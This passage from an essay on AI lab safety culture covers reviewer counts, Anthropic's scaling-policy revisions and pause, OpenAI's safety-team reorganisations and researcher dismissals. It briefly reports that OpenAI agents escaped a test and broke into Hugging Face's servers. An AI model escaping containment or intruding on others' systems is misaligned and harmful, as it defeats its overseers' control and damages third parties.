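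But there are few good examples of such organisations. Raemon found mainly nuclear power plants, airports and aircraft carriers. He thinks this is partly because researchers have neglected the subject, but mostly because people are not very good at reliability. The Berkeley researchers also chose organisations with good records, so they could not tell how many others had similar habits and failed anyway. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and that leave little time to correct mistakes. The political scientist Scott Sagan later found a series of near-accidents in the handling of American nuclear weapons, whose safety record had seemed excellent.

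AI labs also differ from aircraft carriers. A carrier crew performs the same operations thousands of times, but a lab trains only a few of its largest models each year, and each may behave in new ways. Labs, unlike carriers, may also lose customers to a rival if they delay a release.

### When more reviewers are worth the delay

A calculation of approval rates gives a more general reason for formal review. Suppose a lab considers 100 releases, 90 of them safe and 10 dangerous. As in the earlier example based on Sah and Stiglitz, each reviewer independently approves 90% of the safe releases and 40% of the dangerous ones. But this time, one dangerous release does as much harm as 100 safe ones do good.

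| Reviewers who must all agree | Safe releases | Dangerous releases | Net gain, counted in safe releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0 | 4.00 | −319 |
| 3 | 65.6 | 0.64 | 2 |
| 6 | 47.8 | 0.04 | 44 |
| 8 | 38.7 | 0.01 | 38 |

Six reviewers are best here, even though they block nearly half of the safe releases. If the extra delay cut the value of every release they approved by 30%, their net gain would still be about 29, compared with 2 for three reviewers.

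The benefit of adding reviewers depends on their making different mistakes. Suppose that one of the ten dangerous models passes every review because all the reviewers trust the same faulty test. The harm from that release alone would outweigh the gains from all the safe ones, however many reviewers the lab added. NASA had several levels of review, but they relied on much the same analysis of the seals. An outside reviewer who uses different tests may therefore help more than several additional managers.

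### Conviction as a danger

Lambert thinks personal competition drives people to do the hard work that leading models require, but he also thinks strong motivation makes labs less safe and less wise. He considers Anthropic the most motivated lab because its people share a narrow set of beliefs, including that they need to build the technology first. He calls this "a bit of a superhero complex" and thinks it makes Anthropic less safe than OpenAI or Google's Gemini team.

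If he is right, a small lab could be especially dangerous, because everyone in it may believe in its mission. Growth could help by bringing in people who don't think the world depends on their employer. But employees who care less about the mission may also care less about safety.

Amodei sees Anthropic's shared beliefs as a strength. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he says the company has done "an extraordinarily good job, even if not perfect" of staying united. He says employees trust that their colleagues are there for the right reasons, whereas people at some other AI companies, which he does not name, work against one another. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares Amodei's frankness with staff to the investor Ray Dalio's "radical transparency," which some critics say could make employees more guarded.

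Both men could be right, because shared beliefs can unite a lab and still discourage doubts. Raemon also wants everyone at a lab to share a belief, though his is that they may have to stop. Lambert offers his ranking as a judgement and does not compare the labs' accidents or safeguards. The most serious known incident of 2026 involved OpenAI, which revealed in July that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One incident is not enough to rank the labs, but this one does not support Lambert's view.

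### Safety teams at OpenAI

Jan Leike helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024, saying that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic. By August, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left over the previous few months, according to Fortune (2024).

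Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who left, gave a reason more closely connected with growth. He told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research on the risks faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. Small labs rarely have such departments. But his concerns began before the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, when OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees.

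Leike complained about priorities, which top executives set, so his resignation mainly supports the view that the race for products is the danger. It is weak evidence because people who leave in protest are not typical of the staff. The number of departures also doesn't show how much the remaining safety work suffered.

OpenAI has reorganised this work repeatedly since then. It dissolved the superalignment team and later a team that studied readiness for highly capable AI. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides seem to agree that responsibility is now divided by subject.

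One central team would not obviously be safer. TNW points out that a separate team may collect warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists who work beside the engineers understand the models better. But specialists inside a product team may find it harder to object to a release, and there may be nobody to combine the separate risks into one judgement. Jain's position could solve this last problem if she has the authority to refuse a release, as Raemon's advice about a clear owner would suggest.

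In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's ability to attack computer systems had reached a level the company called critical. This is evidence for written thresholds, since one apparently led to restraint soon after the reorganisation. The evidence is only modest, because OpenAI has not said who made the decision and the recent Hugging Face incident had given it other reasons to be careful.

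### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for models that crossed certain thresholds, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not provide those safeguards in time. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote allowed exceptions if competitors did not meet similar standards, though many people took the promise as binding.

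Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and later led the revision of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he describes protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, as the policy's clearest success. Many teams with different managers and priorities had to contribute. Some built filters into the products, others dealt with customers whom the filters had wrongly blocked, and others made sure that partner companies used the same filters. A public goal and a named officer who met with them regularly kept the teams working on it. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved such strong protection without something like the policy, though he is unsure it was worth the effort.

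Other parts of the policy worked less well. Employees disagreed about what the security standard required, and Karnofsky worries that the company concentrated on a few prominent measures and neglected many small, dull improvements. The next thresholds seemed to require protection from attackers with a government's resources. He saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing, possibly for several years.

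Finding that a model had crossed one of those thresholds would therefore have been very damaging for Anthropic. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. The situation resembles that of the biology laboratories whose leaders argue for the least demanding category. A threshold works best if the company can accept the consequences of crossing it, because otherwise the people who measure the risk have a reason to underestimate it.

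In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had become more interested in competition and growth than in AI safety.
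- A single company could not meet the strictest requirements alone.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but presented many of the stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. Staff can report possible violations anonymously, and an outside reviewer checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

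Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably because they had never expected the company to pause, and they preferred openness about this to a promise it would not keep. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they fear that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return.

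The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July 8. Frequent revision can correct mistakes, but it also makes it harder for employees and outsiders to notice a gradual loosening of the kind Vaughan described. Anthropic has made some progress on the new goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, nearly three months early. The target was for the system to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public reward programme combined, and the company judged the result itself.

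On November 10, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this on the models it expected to build, not on observations of current ones. The announcement is roughly what Karnofsky had hoped for, since he expected the company to be more honest about risk once admitting it no longer required a pause. Anthropic could also have been cautious for legal reasons, because companies must warn investors of likely problems.

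Then, on November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay that announced the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ...". The decision shows that a lab with more than 5,000 employees can stop something important. Pausing public releases is an easier test than the one Raemon had in mind, though, because a lab can still train new models and use them itself.

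The revision gives some support to all three views. The success with jailbreaks is evidence for having named owners and written goals. The pressure to conclude that risk was low supports Raemon's fear that people will bend the rules, although that pressure came more from how damaging a pause would be than from the company's size. Competition was one of Anthropic's main reasons for dropping its promise, as Lambert's view would predict. This evidence is weak because most of the inside account comes from Karnofsky, who favoured the change and works for the company.

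Anthropic has also lost a senior safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, who resigned two weeks before the revision with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). His worries extended well beyond AI, so his departure is weak evidence of how Anthropic handles safety.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

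OpenAI said that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also denied that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

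The three gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. The three write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure people could still monitor how AI models reason. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and he believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

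They also claimed that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise safety concerns or work with outsiders. They said employees could disagree openly before the dismissals, and 394 had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. If OpenAI had about 4,500 employees at the time, that was nearly 9% of its staff. The claim about fear is plausible, given how fear silenced managers at Nokia. But the three had an interest in defending their conduct, and nobody has published a survey or a count of safety concerns from before and after October.

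If the researchers' account is right, this case moderately supports the fear that warnings stop getting through. If OpenAI's account is right, the company was enforcing rules it needs, because stolen information about a powerful model could itself be dangerous. Growth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had already dismissed two other researchers for alleged leaks in 2024, when it had only about 1,000 employees. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, by Woo and Palazzolo, identified them as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team.

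The three researchers asked for clearer rules rather than less bureaucracy. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that employees were now "left guessing where the line is". They wanted OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Written rules on working with outsiders could protect both the company's secrets and an employee who has to tell an outside investigator that something went wrong.
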